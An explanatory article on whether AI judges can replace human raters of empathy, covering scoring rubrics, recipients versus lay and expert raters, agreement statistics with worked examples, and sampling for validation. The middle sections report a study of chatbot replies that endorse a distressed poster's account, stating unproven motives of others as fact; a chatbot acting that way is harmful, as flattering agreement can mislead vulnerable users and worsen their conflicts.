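# Can AI empathy ratings replace human raters, and how should an AI judge be validated?

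## What an empathy rating measures and how agreement between raters is calculated

An empathy rating is a number that a reader gives to a message or a whole conversation for how well one person responds to another's feelings and situation. Psychotherapy researchers have had scales for this since at least the 1960s, and for most of that time people did the scoring. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are now prompted or trained to do it too, and a model used this way is called an AI judge. Developers use the scores to compare and train chatbots. Whether an AI judge can replace human raters depends on how closely its scores match theirs, which depends on what the humans were rating and what counts as a match.

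*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) describes a rubric called EPITOME, a set of three written questions, each scored from 0 to 2. For example, someone might write on a support forum that they are about to have an anxiety attack, and another user might reply, "Everything will be fine. Try talking to friends." This exchange combines three separate examples from the paper: the post and the two halves of the reply. "Everything will be fine" scores 1 for emotional reactions because it hints at concern without naming a feeling. The advice adds no points. The reply scores 0 on the other two questions because it shows no understanding of what an anxiety attack is like and doesn't ask the poster anything, so its total is 1 out of 6.

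A rater could also score the same reply on a second rubric, Lend an Ear, which covers three helpful behaviours and three unwanted ones that tend to hurt, each from 1 to 5. The rater might give it 1 for validating emotions, 1 for encouraging the person to say more and 1 for demonstrating understanding. On the unwanted behaviours, the rater might give 5 for unsolicited advice, 1 for turning the conversation to oneself and 3 for dismissing emotions, since "everything will be fine" doesn't address the fear. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) add the scores for the helpful behaviours and subtract those for the unwanted ones. That gives 3 − 9 = −6, on a range from −12 to +12.

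So the same four words of reassurance earn a little credit on one rubric and a penalty on the other, though neither rater has made a mistake. An empathy score is hard to interpret without knowing what question the rater was answering about the text.

### Empathy in the words

All such rubrics score empathic communication. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for words that acknowledge another person's emotions, experiences and perspective and respond to them with care, so that the person feels understood. The term describes the text, whether or not the writer feels anything.

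Many familiar definitions treat empathy as something inside a person. *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations* (2022), a study of online peer support, quoted the psychologist Carl Rogers in its instructions to participants. He defined empathy as a therapist's ability and willingness to understand a client's thoughts and struggles from the client's point of view. A rater cannot observe ability or willingness in a transcript. If a language model wrote the reply, rating its inner empathy would also require assuming an answer to whether a model can have empathy at all, which no transcript can settle.

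In people, too, feeling empathy and expressing it can differ. In a 2026 experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 968 Americans each offered support in three short text conversations to an AI partner playing someone with a trouble such as a lost job or a parent's death. Self-reported trait empathy, measured with two standard questionnaires, accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in how empathic the participants' messages scored. After their conversations, 87% of participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the scorer put only 9% at that level. The scorer was an AI judge running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, so some of that gap may be due to the judge's strictness. Strictness alone could not explain the weak correlation, because it would lower everyone's score without changing their order. Kumar and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to a real difference between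 feeling empathy and expressing it, but random error in the judge or the questionnaires could also contribute.

The empathy a message expresses may differ from the empathy its reader perceives. Sharma and colleagues chose to rate expressed empathy partly because asking distressed forum users to rate the replies they receive is difficult and carries ethical risks.

### Four rubrics

Four rubrics recur in the research on AI judges, and Kumar and colleagues (2025) tested all four with experts, lay raters and language models.

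| Rubric | Scale | Questions | A sample question | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 1–5 | 3 | Did the reply show an understanding of the speaker's feelings? | Chats between two crowdworkers, about 5 turns |
| EPITOME | 0–2 | 3 | Does the reply try to explore the seeker's experiences and feelings? | A forum post and one reply |
| Perceived Empathy | 1–7 | 9 | How far would reading the reply make the person feel understood? | A personal account and one written reply |
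| Lend an Ear | 1–5 | 6 | How far did the supporter dismiss their partner's emotions? | Live role-play with an AI partner, about 13 turns |

The oldest example is Empathetic Dialogues, introduced in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models* (Rashkin, Smith and colleagues, 2018). The study recruited 810 online workers and paired them. One worker described a situation tied to an emotion such as pride or fear, and the other responded without seeing the emotion label. Raters then scored chatbots' replies to the same kind of story on three questions, using a scale where 1 means "not at all", 3 "somewhat" and 5 "very much". Only one question concerns empathy. The other two cover whether the reply is on topic and whether the language is clear. The empathy score therefore depends on one broad question, and each rater has to decide alone what counts as showing understanding.

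EPITOME divides empathy into three mechanisms that a rater can identify. Emotional reactions express the responder's own warmth or concern, as "I feel really sad for you" does strongly. Interpretations communicate an understanding of what the other person is going through. "I understand how you feel" is weak because it claims understanding without showing any, while "This must be terrifying" is strong. Explorations probe for what the person has not yet said. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong. Advice alone, however sensible, scores 0 on all three mechanisms. Raters also highlight the words that justify each score.

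The EPITOME rubric suits some conversations better than others. *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries* (2026) adapts it to decide what kind of empathy a patient's written question calls for. The adapted version leaves out explorations, on the grounds that follow-up probing belongs in conversations with more than one turn.

The nine Perceived Empathy questions come from *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Six are about whether the reply would make the person feel understood, validated, affirmed, accepted, cared for and seen. The other three cover emotional support, practical support and how much effort the writer seems to have made. To answer the first six, an observer has to predict how someone else would feel, which is a different task from checking whether a message contains a question.

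Lend an Ear is the only one of the four that scores harmful behaviour directly. On EPITOME, a cold reply and an insulting reply both get 0. On Lend an Ear, a reply can validate the person's feelings and still lose points for giving too much advice. However, a high score is good on some questions and bad on others, so any single total depends on how the scores are combined.

### Who does the rating

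Three kinds of people can answer these questions, and one is the recipient, the person the reply was addressed to. In the study behind Perceived Empathy, 501 people recorded a difficult situation from their own lives, received a written response from a person or a chatbot, and rated how heard it made them feel. Only the recipient has direct access to that feeling. But a recipient's rating can also reflect things outside the text. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* describes an experiment in which recipients felt more heard and understood when they believed a human had written the response. An AI judge that sees only the text cannot reproduce that part of a recipient's score unless someone tells it what the recipient believed.

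Lay observers read an exchange between other people and have no special training in empathy. They are usually paid workers from an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Some get a little instruction. For example, Sharma and colleagues trained eight freelancers through phone calls totaling 30 minutes to an hour, plus feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts, before collecting their scores on about 10,000 post-and-reply pairs.

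Expert observers bring professional knowledge of supportive communication or therapy. Kumar and colleagues (2025) used three of their co-authors as experts, two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each answered 1,050 questions about 200 conversations. *Can AI Relate* (2024), a study of language models' replies to people seeking mental health support, had clinicians rate the replies on EPITOME and paid them $300 an hour.

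Reference ratings are the human scores against which an AI judge is tested, and they can come from any of these groups.

### How an AI judge produces a score

Setting up an AI judge mostly involves writing a prompt. Kumar and colleagues (2025) began theirs by telling the model to act as an expert in empathic communication, then gave it annotated examples of flawed supportive replies. In one, a person says that they feel overwhelmed and exhausted, the supporter immediately asks how they have tried to recharge, and a note explains that the supporter should have acknowledged the exhaustion first. The prompt then includes three conversations with expert scores to show the model how to use the scale. It ends with the conversation to be judged, the rubric's exact question, and an instruction to answer with only a number. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how random its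 output is, to zero.

In chain-of-thought prompting, a variant of this method, the model writes out its reasoning before giving the score. This reasoning helps people check surprising results, although it may not accurately describe how the model produced the score.

The opening part of such a prompt explains the scale and also presents a view of good support, roughly that validating feelings should come before solving problems. The model then applies that view to whichever rubric follows, so changing the guidance may change the scores even if the rubric's wording stays the same. For testing, the AI judge is therefore the model together with its whole prompt.

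In another design, Sharma and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, to predict their human scores, then ran it over 235,000 exchanges from a peer-support platform. A judge can also compare conversations instead of scoring them. In the 2026 experiment, GPT-4o scored each conversation separately on the six Lend an Ear behaviours, and an AI judge also picked the more empathic of two conversations 50,000 times. The researchers turned those choices into a ranking with the Elo system from chess, in which the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected.

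Making those 50,000 comparisons with human raters would be slow and expensive, which is why people want a substitute. To check the ranking, Kumar and colleagues had 150 people make 10 comparisons each, paying each person about $3 for about 15 minutes of work. At that rate, 50,000 human comparisons would take 1,250 hours and cost $15,000. Clinicians working at the same speed for $300 an hour would cost $375,000. Developers would also need new ratings whenever they changed the chatbot.

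Empathy scores have two uses. They can be used as a measurement, to compare two chatbots or the same people before and after coaching. They can also be used as a reward, which a training procedure pushes a model to increase. A judge's mistakes in measurement affect only the reported results, because the replies already exist, whereas scores used as a reward change what the trained model writes.

### Agreement on four replies

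Suppose a human rater scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, and an AI judge scores the same replies 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge puts the replies in the same order, with the same gaps between them, but scores each one a point too high. A judge's inflation is the average amount by which its scores exceed the reference ratings, which here is exactly 1. The choice of statistic determines how good this judge looks, because its scores correlate perfectly with the human's but never match them exactly.

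Exact agreement is the share of replies that get the same number from both raters. Here it is 0%.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The calculation starts by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores. The human's average is 2.5, which leaves −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The judge's average is 3.5, which leaves the same four numbers. The correlation is therefore 1.00 despite the judge's inflated scores, because subtracting the averages removes the inflation.

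Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance. In the EPITOME data, Sharma and colleagues' raters found no exploration in 2,600 of the 3,081 Reddit pairs they scored. A judge that always answered 0 would match the human score in 84% of cases without detecting any explorations, but its kappa would be 0. Plain kappa can also be harsh, because it gives no credit for near misses. In the worked example, the judge is never more than a point away from the human score but never matches it exactly. Pairing every human score with every judge score gives 3 matches in 16, so the agreement expected by chance is 18.75%. Kappa is therefore (0 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875) = −0.23, which is worse than chance.

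Weighted kappa fixes this by counting small disagreements as lesser errors than large ones. The usual version, quadratic weighted kappa, squares each difference between ratings. The squared difference here is 1 for every reply, so the observed average is 1. Across the same 16 pairings used to calculate chance agreement, the squared differences add up to 56, so the average expected by chance is 3.5. Quadratic weighted kappa is then 1 − 1/3.5 = 0.71. Without squaring, the chance average is 1.5 and weighted kappa is 1 − 1/1.5 = 0.33. The same ratings give both figures, so a paper that reports a weighted kappa has to name the weights. Kumar and colleagues (2025) use the quadratic form.

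Krippendorff's alpha is also one minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, and it can handle any number of raters. Chance disagreement is calculated by pooling all the scores, regardless of who gave them. The eight scores here form 28 possible pairs with an average squared difference of 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, starts from the spread of the scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by that same variance plus the unwanted variance. What a researcher wants to detect here is the real difference between replies, which has a variance of 1.67. The two raters' averages, 2.5 and 3.5, differ too, and that adds an unwanted variance of 0.5. Once both of these are accounted for, no random error is left over. The consistency form of the ICC ignores the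 difference between the raters' averages:

1.67 / (1.67 + 0) = 1.00

The absolute-agreement form counts it as error:

1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.77

Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both. When the consistency figure is clearly the larger, one rater is systematically higher than the other.

Whether raters need to agree on exact scores or only on rankings depends on how the ratings will be used. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with photographs: raters who score at different levels can still identify the most and least attractive faces, but not which faces reach a fixed score. Similarly, if a judge scores two chatbots one point too high, the better one still ranks higher. But if a company releases any chatbot that averages at least 4, that judge will pass one that people would give a 3.

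A constant error is also easy to fix by subtracting a point. Another judge might give the four replies 2, 1, 4 and 3, again missing by exactly one point every time. Its scores are not inflated on average, but it swaps the first reply with the second and the third with the fourth. Correlation falls to 0.60, quadratic weighted kappa is also 0.60, and subtracting a constant cannot correct the order.

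*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a protocol for a review of measurement methods, distinguishes reliability, the ability of an instrument to tell one object from another, from agreement, the degree to which scores are identical. Kappa, alpha and the ICC all measure the raters' errors relative to how much the scores vary, so their values change with the set of replies even if the judge stays the same. Below, the generous judge from the worked example scores the original four replies and then four that are more alike, which the human scores 2, 2, 3 and 3.

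| Statistic | Human 1, 2, 3, 4; judge 2, 3, 4, 5 | Human 2, 2, 3, 3; judge 3, 3, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% | 0% |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa, quadratic | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 0.13 |

The judge scores one point too high throughout, yet weighted kappa falls by more than half. A low kappa can therefore result from a poor judge or from replies that hardly differ in quality, so comparing kappas across two datasets partly compares how varied the replies were. Researchers often label kappa values, for example calling 0.60 or more "substantial". Kumar and colleagues (2025) call such cut-offs arbitrary and instead compare the judge's kappa with the agreement between human experts on the same conversations and the same question.

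## Choosing whose judgment the AI judge should reproduce

Comparing a judge's kappa with the agreement between experts assumes that the judge should match experts. The judge could also be matched to recipients or lay observers, and the choice can change the result a great deal. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 score chatbot replies to posts by troubled Reddit users on how far each reply endorsed the poster's account of what had happened. Claude's scores had a weighted kappa of 0.65 with the average of two clinically trained raters and 0.34 with the average of the lay raters, so a developer could truthfully report either number as the judge's agreement with humans.

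Groups of people can disagree about whether one writer is more empathic than another. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, review 15 studies, one of which compared answers by GPT-4 and by rheumatologists to questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease. Rheumatologists and people with lupus both scored the answers for empathy from 0 to 10. On the English answers, the patients put GPT-4 ahead by 1.32 points, while the rheumatologists' scores differed by only 0.13, well within chance. On the Chinese answers, the rheumatologists gave GPT-4 a reliable lead of 0.48, while the patients' difference of 0.18 could have been chance. An AI judge that scored GPT-4 far ahead on the English answers would have agreed with the patients but not the rheumatologists, so whether it could replace human raters in that study depends on which raters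 it was meant to replace.

### Recipients, and whether feeling understood does any good

Recipients know directly whether they felt understood, which is one reason to use their ratings. Another is that, in psychotherapy research, clients' ratings of their therapists correlate with how well the therapy works.

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 samples covering 6,138 clients and found that measures of the therapist's empathy correlated with the client's outcome at 0.28 (95% interval 0.23 to 0.33). Squaring the correlation shows that about 8% of the variation in outcomes is associated with empathy. An earlier edition of the analysis (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2011) found a correlation of 0.31 in 59 samples, so the estimate has stayed fairly stable as studies accumulated.

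Clients' ratings of therapist empathy predicted outcome better than ratings from therapists or outside observers, according to an account of the 2018 analysis on Mad in America, a website that covers mental health research. *Perceived Psychotherapist's Empathy and Therapy Motivation as Determinants of Long-Term Therapy Success*, a study of inpatient therapy, cites two meta-analyses that found the same order. That order doesn't show how much less accurately observers' ratings predict outcome. Observers' ratings were still useful, since Elliott and colleagues found that ratings from clients, observers and therapists all predicted outcome better than tests of empathic accuracy, which measure how correctly a therapist can tell what the client thinks or feels.

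In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients' ratings of their oncologists' empathy averaged 85, while the oncologists' ratings of their own empathy averaged 62. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.12. Patients' ratings were related to their satisfaction and to their anxiety after the consultation, but the oncologists' ratings were related to neither. These results count against asking professionals to rate themselves, as does Kumar and colleagues' experiment, in which supporters overrated their own messages. They don't count against asking experts to rate someone else's work.

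The therapy evidence calls for caution. If the same client reports both the therapist's empathy and the improvement, a general liking for the therapist could raise both ratings. Improvement may also lead a client to see the therapist as more understanding. And clients in the 2018 analysis had an average of 25 sessions, far more contact than a single chatbot reply. The correlations make recipients the natural standard for felt understanding, but they are weaker evidence that whatever pleases a recipient is good for them.

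### What trained raters notice

A reply can comfort someone while confirming a belief that is making things worse. Suppose a person writes that a friend cancelled dinner because the friend doesn't care about them. One reply might say that it makes sense to feel hurt. Another might say "They clearly don't respect you," an example from Chi and colleagues' rubric. Both take the person's side in tone, but only the second states the friend's motive as a fact, though the responder can't know it. A third might ask whether the friend could have had other reasons.

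Chi and colleagues built their study around this difference. They took 2,991 posts from four Reddit communities, two where people vent and two where they ask for advice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna answered each post three times, once with no special instruction, once instructed to reply as a close friend, and once instructed to reply as a licensed therapist. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, then scored the replies for nine behaviours. They marked whether each behaviour was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. Both judges scored 8,930 of the roughly 9,000 replies.

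The researchers ran a factor analysis, a method that finds which scores tend to rise and fall together, and the nine behaviours fell into three groups:

- Soothe covers validating the person's feelings, calming them down and affirming their worth.
- Reframe covers offering another interpretation, explaining the psychology behind a reaction and gently questioning the person's moral view.
- Endorse covers agreeing with the person's account of why something happened, agreeing with their judgment of who is to blame, and raising the emotional temperature.

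Endorse had almost no correlation with Soothe (0.04) or Reframe (−0.10), so how comforting a reply is barely predicts whether it also endorses the poster's version of events. Neither EPITOME nor Lend an Ear measures endorsement. Replies that endorse the poster's version might even score higher on the Perceived Empathy questions, which ask whether a person would feel validated and affirmed.

The personas separated the behaviours further, though the shifts were modest. Compared with the plain replies, friend replies scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on Soothe and therapist replies 0.48 higher. On Endorse, friend replies scored 0.21 higher and therapist replies 0.10 lower, while on Reframe, friend replies scored 0.08 lower and therapist replies 0.22 higher. Friend replies were 13 percentage points more likely than therapist replies to assert an unproven motive or outcome and 7 points more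 likely to agree about blame, but no more likely to intensify the emotion, so heated language doesn't explain their extra endorsement.

All of that depends on the AI judges, so Chi and colleagues checked them against people. Two raters from a university's professional counselling programme independently scored 60 of the replies without knowing the persona or the AI scores. The researchers also recruited 94 American adults through Prolific. Each read one post and scored its three replies on a simplified version of the same rubric, so every reply got about three lay ratings. The table gives quadratic weighted kappas for the replies that both experts scored.

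| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max with the experts' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with the experts' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay raters' average with the experts' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| One expert with the other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |

Both AI judges came closer to the experts than the lay raters did on every factor, and the gap was widest on Endorse. Individual lay raters hardly agreed with one another on Endorse (ICC = 0.08, compared with 0.29 for Soothe and 0.27 for Reframe).

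Chi and colleagues also checked whether lay raters noticed the behaviour at all. Both experts marked an endorsing behaviour as present in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters caught 18 of them, or 60% (interval 42% to 75%). Where both experts marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time, so the lay raters' errors on endorsement were mostly misses. The pattern was reversed for soothing. Lay majorities caught 86% of the cases that both experts had marked, but they also reported soothing in 41% of the cases where both experts had found none.

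The same people rated the friend and therapist replies almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The difference was well under the half point that the researchers had set in advance as the limit for treating ratings as equivalent. Ratings of how desirable the replies were didn't differ reliably among the personas either. The readers could still tell the replies apart better than chance, picking the right persona 48% of the time when guessing would give 33%.

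### How much weight the expert standard can bear

These results don't make a strong case for using the experts as the standard, because the two trained raters agreed only moderately (0.40, in the last row) on endorsement, the behaviour that matters most to the paper's argument. The interval runs from 0.04, which would mean they barely agreed at all, to 0.64. With only 60 replies and two raters, the study is too small to show which end is nearer the truth.

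The AI judges agreed with the experts' average better than the experts agreed with each other, because averaging two people's ratings cancels some of each one's quirks and makes the average easier to match than either person's ratings. Chi and colleagues warn against reading this as a sign that the judges outperformed the humans. Comparing the AI judges with the lay raters is fairer because both were measured against the same target, but the lay raters used a simplified rubric and had no training. Some of their disadvantage may have come from the instructions rather than from being laypeople.

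The selection of replies probably raised the kappas too. Strong endorsement is fairly rare, so the researchers used Qwen's own Endorse scores to pick a sample with plenty of high and low cases. That was sensible for a small study, but a wider spread of scores tends to raise kappa, as in the worked example in the previous section. Agreement on an ordinary batch of replies could well be lower.

By contrast, the 30 confirmed cases include only those on which both experts agreed, out of 180 judgments (60 replies, each judged for three endorsing behaviours). If anything, these should have been the easy cases, yet lay majorities missed 12 of them. A miss here means that lay readers disagreed with two people with counselling training. Chi and colleagues didn't measure the replies' effects on anyone, so the misses don't show that posters came to harm. They also point out that endorsement is sometimes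 the right response, for instance to someone who really has been treated badly.

The study shows only that overall helpfulness ratings can stay flat while a specific behaviour changes, and that trained people who are asked about that behaviour can find cases that ordinary readers overlook. Expertise is most valuable when the question is that specific. Experts have no such advantage over anyone else when they give a general impression of how warm a reply is.

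### Lay raters as a sample of the public

Lay raters also have advantages. Most people who use a chatbot have no clinical training, so a lay panel resembles them more than a panel of counsellors does. It is also much cheaper to assemble. Kumar and colleagues found that crowd ratings were closer to recipients' ratings than experts' ratings were, which suggests that expertise can make raters worse at judging how the recipient feels.

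From this point of view, the equal helpfulness scores in Chi and colleagues' study are not a mistake. They show a developer who wants to know which persona people prefer that people like both about equally. An AI judge that marked the friend persona down for endorsement would predict those preferences less accurately, even if the counselling-trained raters approved of the lower score.

Lay readers didn't penalise the friend replies, perhaps because they didn't see the endorsement, or perhaps because they saw it and didn't mind. The 12 misses support the first explanation, because the rubric had asked about the behaviour directly. But the lay majority did see the other 18, and nothing in the helpfulness ratings shows that they held these against the replies. Which explanation is right matters to a developer, because training could help people who overlook endorsement. People who like endorsement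 and experts who worry about it disagree about what good support is, and more careful reading won't settle that.

Whether a lay panel resembles the public depends on who is on it. Chi and colleagues' raters were adults in the United States who were paid to read about strangers' problems. Someone who has just written a post about their own problem, however, knows things that aren't in it and may badly want the reply to agree with them.

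### Most comparisons with clinicians used onlookers

The distinction between recipients and observers matters for the now common claim that AI is more empathic than doctors. Howcroft and colleagues found that in 13 of their 15 studies, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher on empathy than health professionals. They could pool 13 of the 15 studies, which gave an average difference of 0.87 standard deviations in favour of ChatGPT (interval 0.54 to 1.20). They translate this as roughly two points on a ten-point scale, or a 73% chance that a ChatGPT reply would come across as more empathic than a professional's.

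All the raters were observers. Some were doctors or nurses, some were laypeople or students, and some were patients standing in for the patient who had asked the question. In the best known of the studies, from 2023, health professionals read answers to medical questions from Reddit and rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathic, against 4.6% of the physicians'. That gap reflects the opinions of other health professionals, not those of the people who had asked the questions.

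The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation that reflects real differences between studies, was 97%. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated empathy measure, most often a single question. The two exceptions to the chatbots' success were both in dermatology, and in one of them the result again depended on the rater. Physicians scored the dermatologists' answers reliably higher than ChatGPT's. Non-physicians also scored them higher, but the difference could have been due to chance.

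A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies and found a somewhat larger difference of 1.02. It adds less evidence than it seems to because its pooled figure partly counts the same ratings as the first review's. Both include the Reddit study and a study of questions about multiple sclerosis.

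Psychologists have found the same pattern outside medicine. The four experiments in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* had 556 participants compare replies to ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. In the third experiment, trained volunteers at a crisis line wrote the human replies, and readers who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's replies 0.83 points more compassionate on a five-point scale. The researchers created the accounts for the study, so there were no real recipients who could have judged the replies.

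None of this makes the ratings wrong. An AI judge that reproduces the 0.87 gap captures something real about how replies strike an onlooker. But that doesn't show it can predict how patients would rate the same replies, and Howcroft and colleagues acknowledge that patients' ratings might have been different.

### The same words with a different name on them

Almost all the studies in that review hid the source of each reply from the raters. This is good practice for comparing texts, but in actual use, people usually know when they are talking to a machine, and knowing this changes how they rate the replies.

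The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that hold the text constant. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* describes nine studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) with more than 6,000 participants. People shared an emotional experience and received a reply written by AI, but the researchers told half of them that another participant had written it. People who thought AI was the author found the replies less empathic, even though the content and quality were identical. The participants were judging replies to their own experiences, so the effect isn't limited to paid onlookers.

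The size of the penalty depended on what the reply expressed. The label made almost no difference when the researchers had the AI focus on showing that it understood the person's emotions, but it mattered when the reply claimed to share the feeling or to care about the person's welfare. Apparently people will believe that a chatbot has understood them but not that it feels for them. Many participants also chose to wait for a human reply rather than get an AI reply at once, and some would wait just to have a person read what they had written, without replying.

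Labels had a similar effect on onlookers. In the crisis-line experiment, GPT-4's advantage fell from 0.83 points to 0.38 when they knew who had written each reply. In the preceding experiment, where the human replies came from people chosen for their empathy, the advantage fell from 0.65 to 0.27. In the experiment on feeling heard described in the previous section, the AI's replies did better when the effect of labels was set aside, but recipients given accurate labels felt equally heard by people and by AI.

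This limits how accurate a text-only judge can be. Suppose recipients give a message 4.2 on average when they think a person wrote it and 3.6 when they think an AI did. The judge has to give the same score in both cases. A score of 3.9 would be off by 0.3 each time, and reading the text better would not remove that error.

Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that the label lowers some ratings more than others, so subtracting 0.6 from every rating would probably not correct for it. A reply that says "my heart aches for you" probably loses more than one that accurately describes the person's predicament, so the ranking of two replies could reverse once readers know the source. It is safer to collect the reference ratings under the label that users will see. Telling the judge what the recipient believes about the source may also help, but the developer has to test whether the judge then adjusts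 its ratings correctly.

Besides authorship, a transcript leaves out the therapist's voice, which also matters to empathy ratings. In *Formality in psychotherapy*, a study of 39 counselling pairs speaking Cantonese, observers watched video recordings and rated empathy on a nine-item scale. One item concerns whether the therapist's voice has energy and varies in pitch, which an AI judge can't assess from a transcript. It would be unfair to count this against the judge if it is rating a text chatbot, but the omission would be serious if the same judge were used on transcripts of phone calls.

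Timing is harder to classify. Elliott et al. (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, looked at therapists' reflections, the statements that play back what a client seems to mean. They concluded that reflections don't help in themselves, and that their effect depends on timing, delivery and how the therapist adjusts them to the client. A rater can see some of this in a full transcript but very little in a single reply, where a badly timed reflection looks the same as a good one.

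Finally, a judge doesn't know the history between two people unless someone supplies it. Only two of the 15 studies in Howcroft and colleagues' review had professionals answering their own patients with access to their records. A short message from a doctor who has treated someone for a year may mean more to that patient than to any outsider, human or AI.

### Matching the standard to the use

Before anyone tests the judge, its developer should write down the claim that the scores will support and choose as raters the people whose opinion would settle that claim. When agreement is 0.65 for one group and 0.34 for another, a developer who chooses after testing will be tempted to find reasons to prefer the first group.

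If a company wants to claim that its users feel understood, it should compare the AI judge's ratings with those of recipients who know as much about who or what wrote the replies as real users do. Asking recipients isn't always practical or ethical, as with the distressed forum users in Sharma and colleagues' study. Lay observers are then a reasonable substitute, provided that the company checks their ratings against those of at least some recipients and describes the result as observers' ratings.

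If the claim is that a chatbot does or doesn't do something specific, such as treating a guess about another person's motives as fact, the AI judge should reproduce the judgments of trained raters who use a written definition of that behaviour and agree with each other. On the evidence so far, two counselling-trained raters would be enough for soothing, but endorsement needs more raters or a clearer definition before anyone validates a judge against their ratings.

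Lay raters are the right standard for predicting which of two replies the public will prefer, even when experts are available. They should come from the population that will use the product, and each reply should have enough raters for their individual noise to average out. Chi and colleagues' study used three lay raters per reply, which was not many given how little they agreed.

No group of raters can settle whether the replies help people, so that claim requires measuring whether users get better. Clients' empathy ratings predict therapy outcomes better than other people's ratings do, but the correlation is 0.28, which leaves most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

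Many projects need more than one of these. A mental health service might want its chatbot to make users feel understood without making their quarrels worse. It should then keep two scores, each with its own human standard, instead of combining them. Suppose a recipient gives a reply 5 for making them feel understood and a trained rater gives it 1 for restraint. The average is 3, the same as for a dull, harmless reply that gets 3 from both, so a judge trained to reproduce the average would be trained to score both replies the same.

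## Collecting the human ratings to test against

Good reference ratings depend on more than choosing the right people. The measured agreement with the same AI judge can change with which conversations the raters read, what they know about each one, and how many of them score it.

### Which conversations people should rate

A judge that will score a support chatbot should be tested on conversations drawn at random from that chatbot's ordinary use. Crowdworkers' practice chats or posts from a public forum may be shorter, calmer or easier to answer, so a judge that agrees well with human raters on those could still disagree with them on real conversations. A company with no users yet can start by collecting conversations with people who resemble its future users, then repeat the test after launch.

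Most replies from one chatbot are about equally good, so a random sample contains few extremes, and a developer may prefer to pick conversations from the whole scale. That makes the judge look better by raising its correlation with the human scores. Suppose the correlation is 0.50 in ordinary use. Then 25% (0.50²) of the variance in the judge's scores follows the human scores and 75% doesn't. If the developer picks conversations whose human scores are spread twice as widely, the first portion quadruples from 25 to 100, because variance depends on the square of the spread. If the judge's errors stay the same size, the other portion stays at 75, and the correlation rises to √(100/175) = 0.76.

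Picking conversations on which the judge and the humans disagree has the opposite effect. Suppose the judge comes within a point of the human average on 900 of 1,000 conversations. A developer looking for its faults might study the 100 misses alongside 100 of the hits, and agreement in that set would be 50% instead of 90%. The set is useful for fixing the judge's prompt, but neither 50% nor the 0.76 above is an estimate of how the judge performs in use.

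A developer can make sure the sample includes answers with extreme scores without distorting it. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) needed people to rate 300 of 2,500 chatbot answers for traits such as caution and wordiness. Contreras chose the answers partly by whether AI judges had scored them in the bottom, middle or top third. Thirds are equal in size, so drawing the same number of answers from each keeps the original proportions.

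Harmful replies are usually too rare for a small random sample to show whether the judge catches them. If 2% of 10,000 replies blame a distressed person for their own trouble, a random sample of 200 will contain about four. The developer has to oversample suspicious replies, for instance by flagging them with a keyword search or another model. Suppose this screen flags 500, and people rate 200 of those and 200 of the other 9,500. They find 60 harmful replies in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample.

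The developer now has 61 harmful replies to test the judge on, but they make up 15% of the sample, so the results need reweighting before they describe ordinary use. Each flagged reply in the sample stands for 2.5 replies (500/200) and each unflagged one for 47.5 (9,500/200). The estimated share of harmful replies is then

(60 × 2.5 + 1 × 47.5) / 10,000 = 1.98%

The same weights apply when calculating agreement. If the judge agrees with the raters on 70% of the flagged replies and 95% of the unflagged ones, the plain average is 82.5% and the weighted average is 93.75%. Almost all of the weighted figure comes from harmless replies, so the developer should also report how many of the 61 harmful replies the judge caught.

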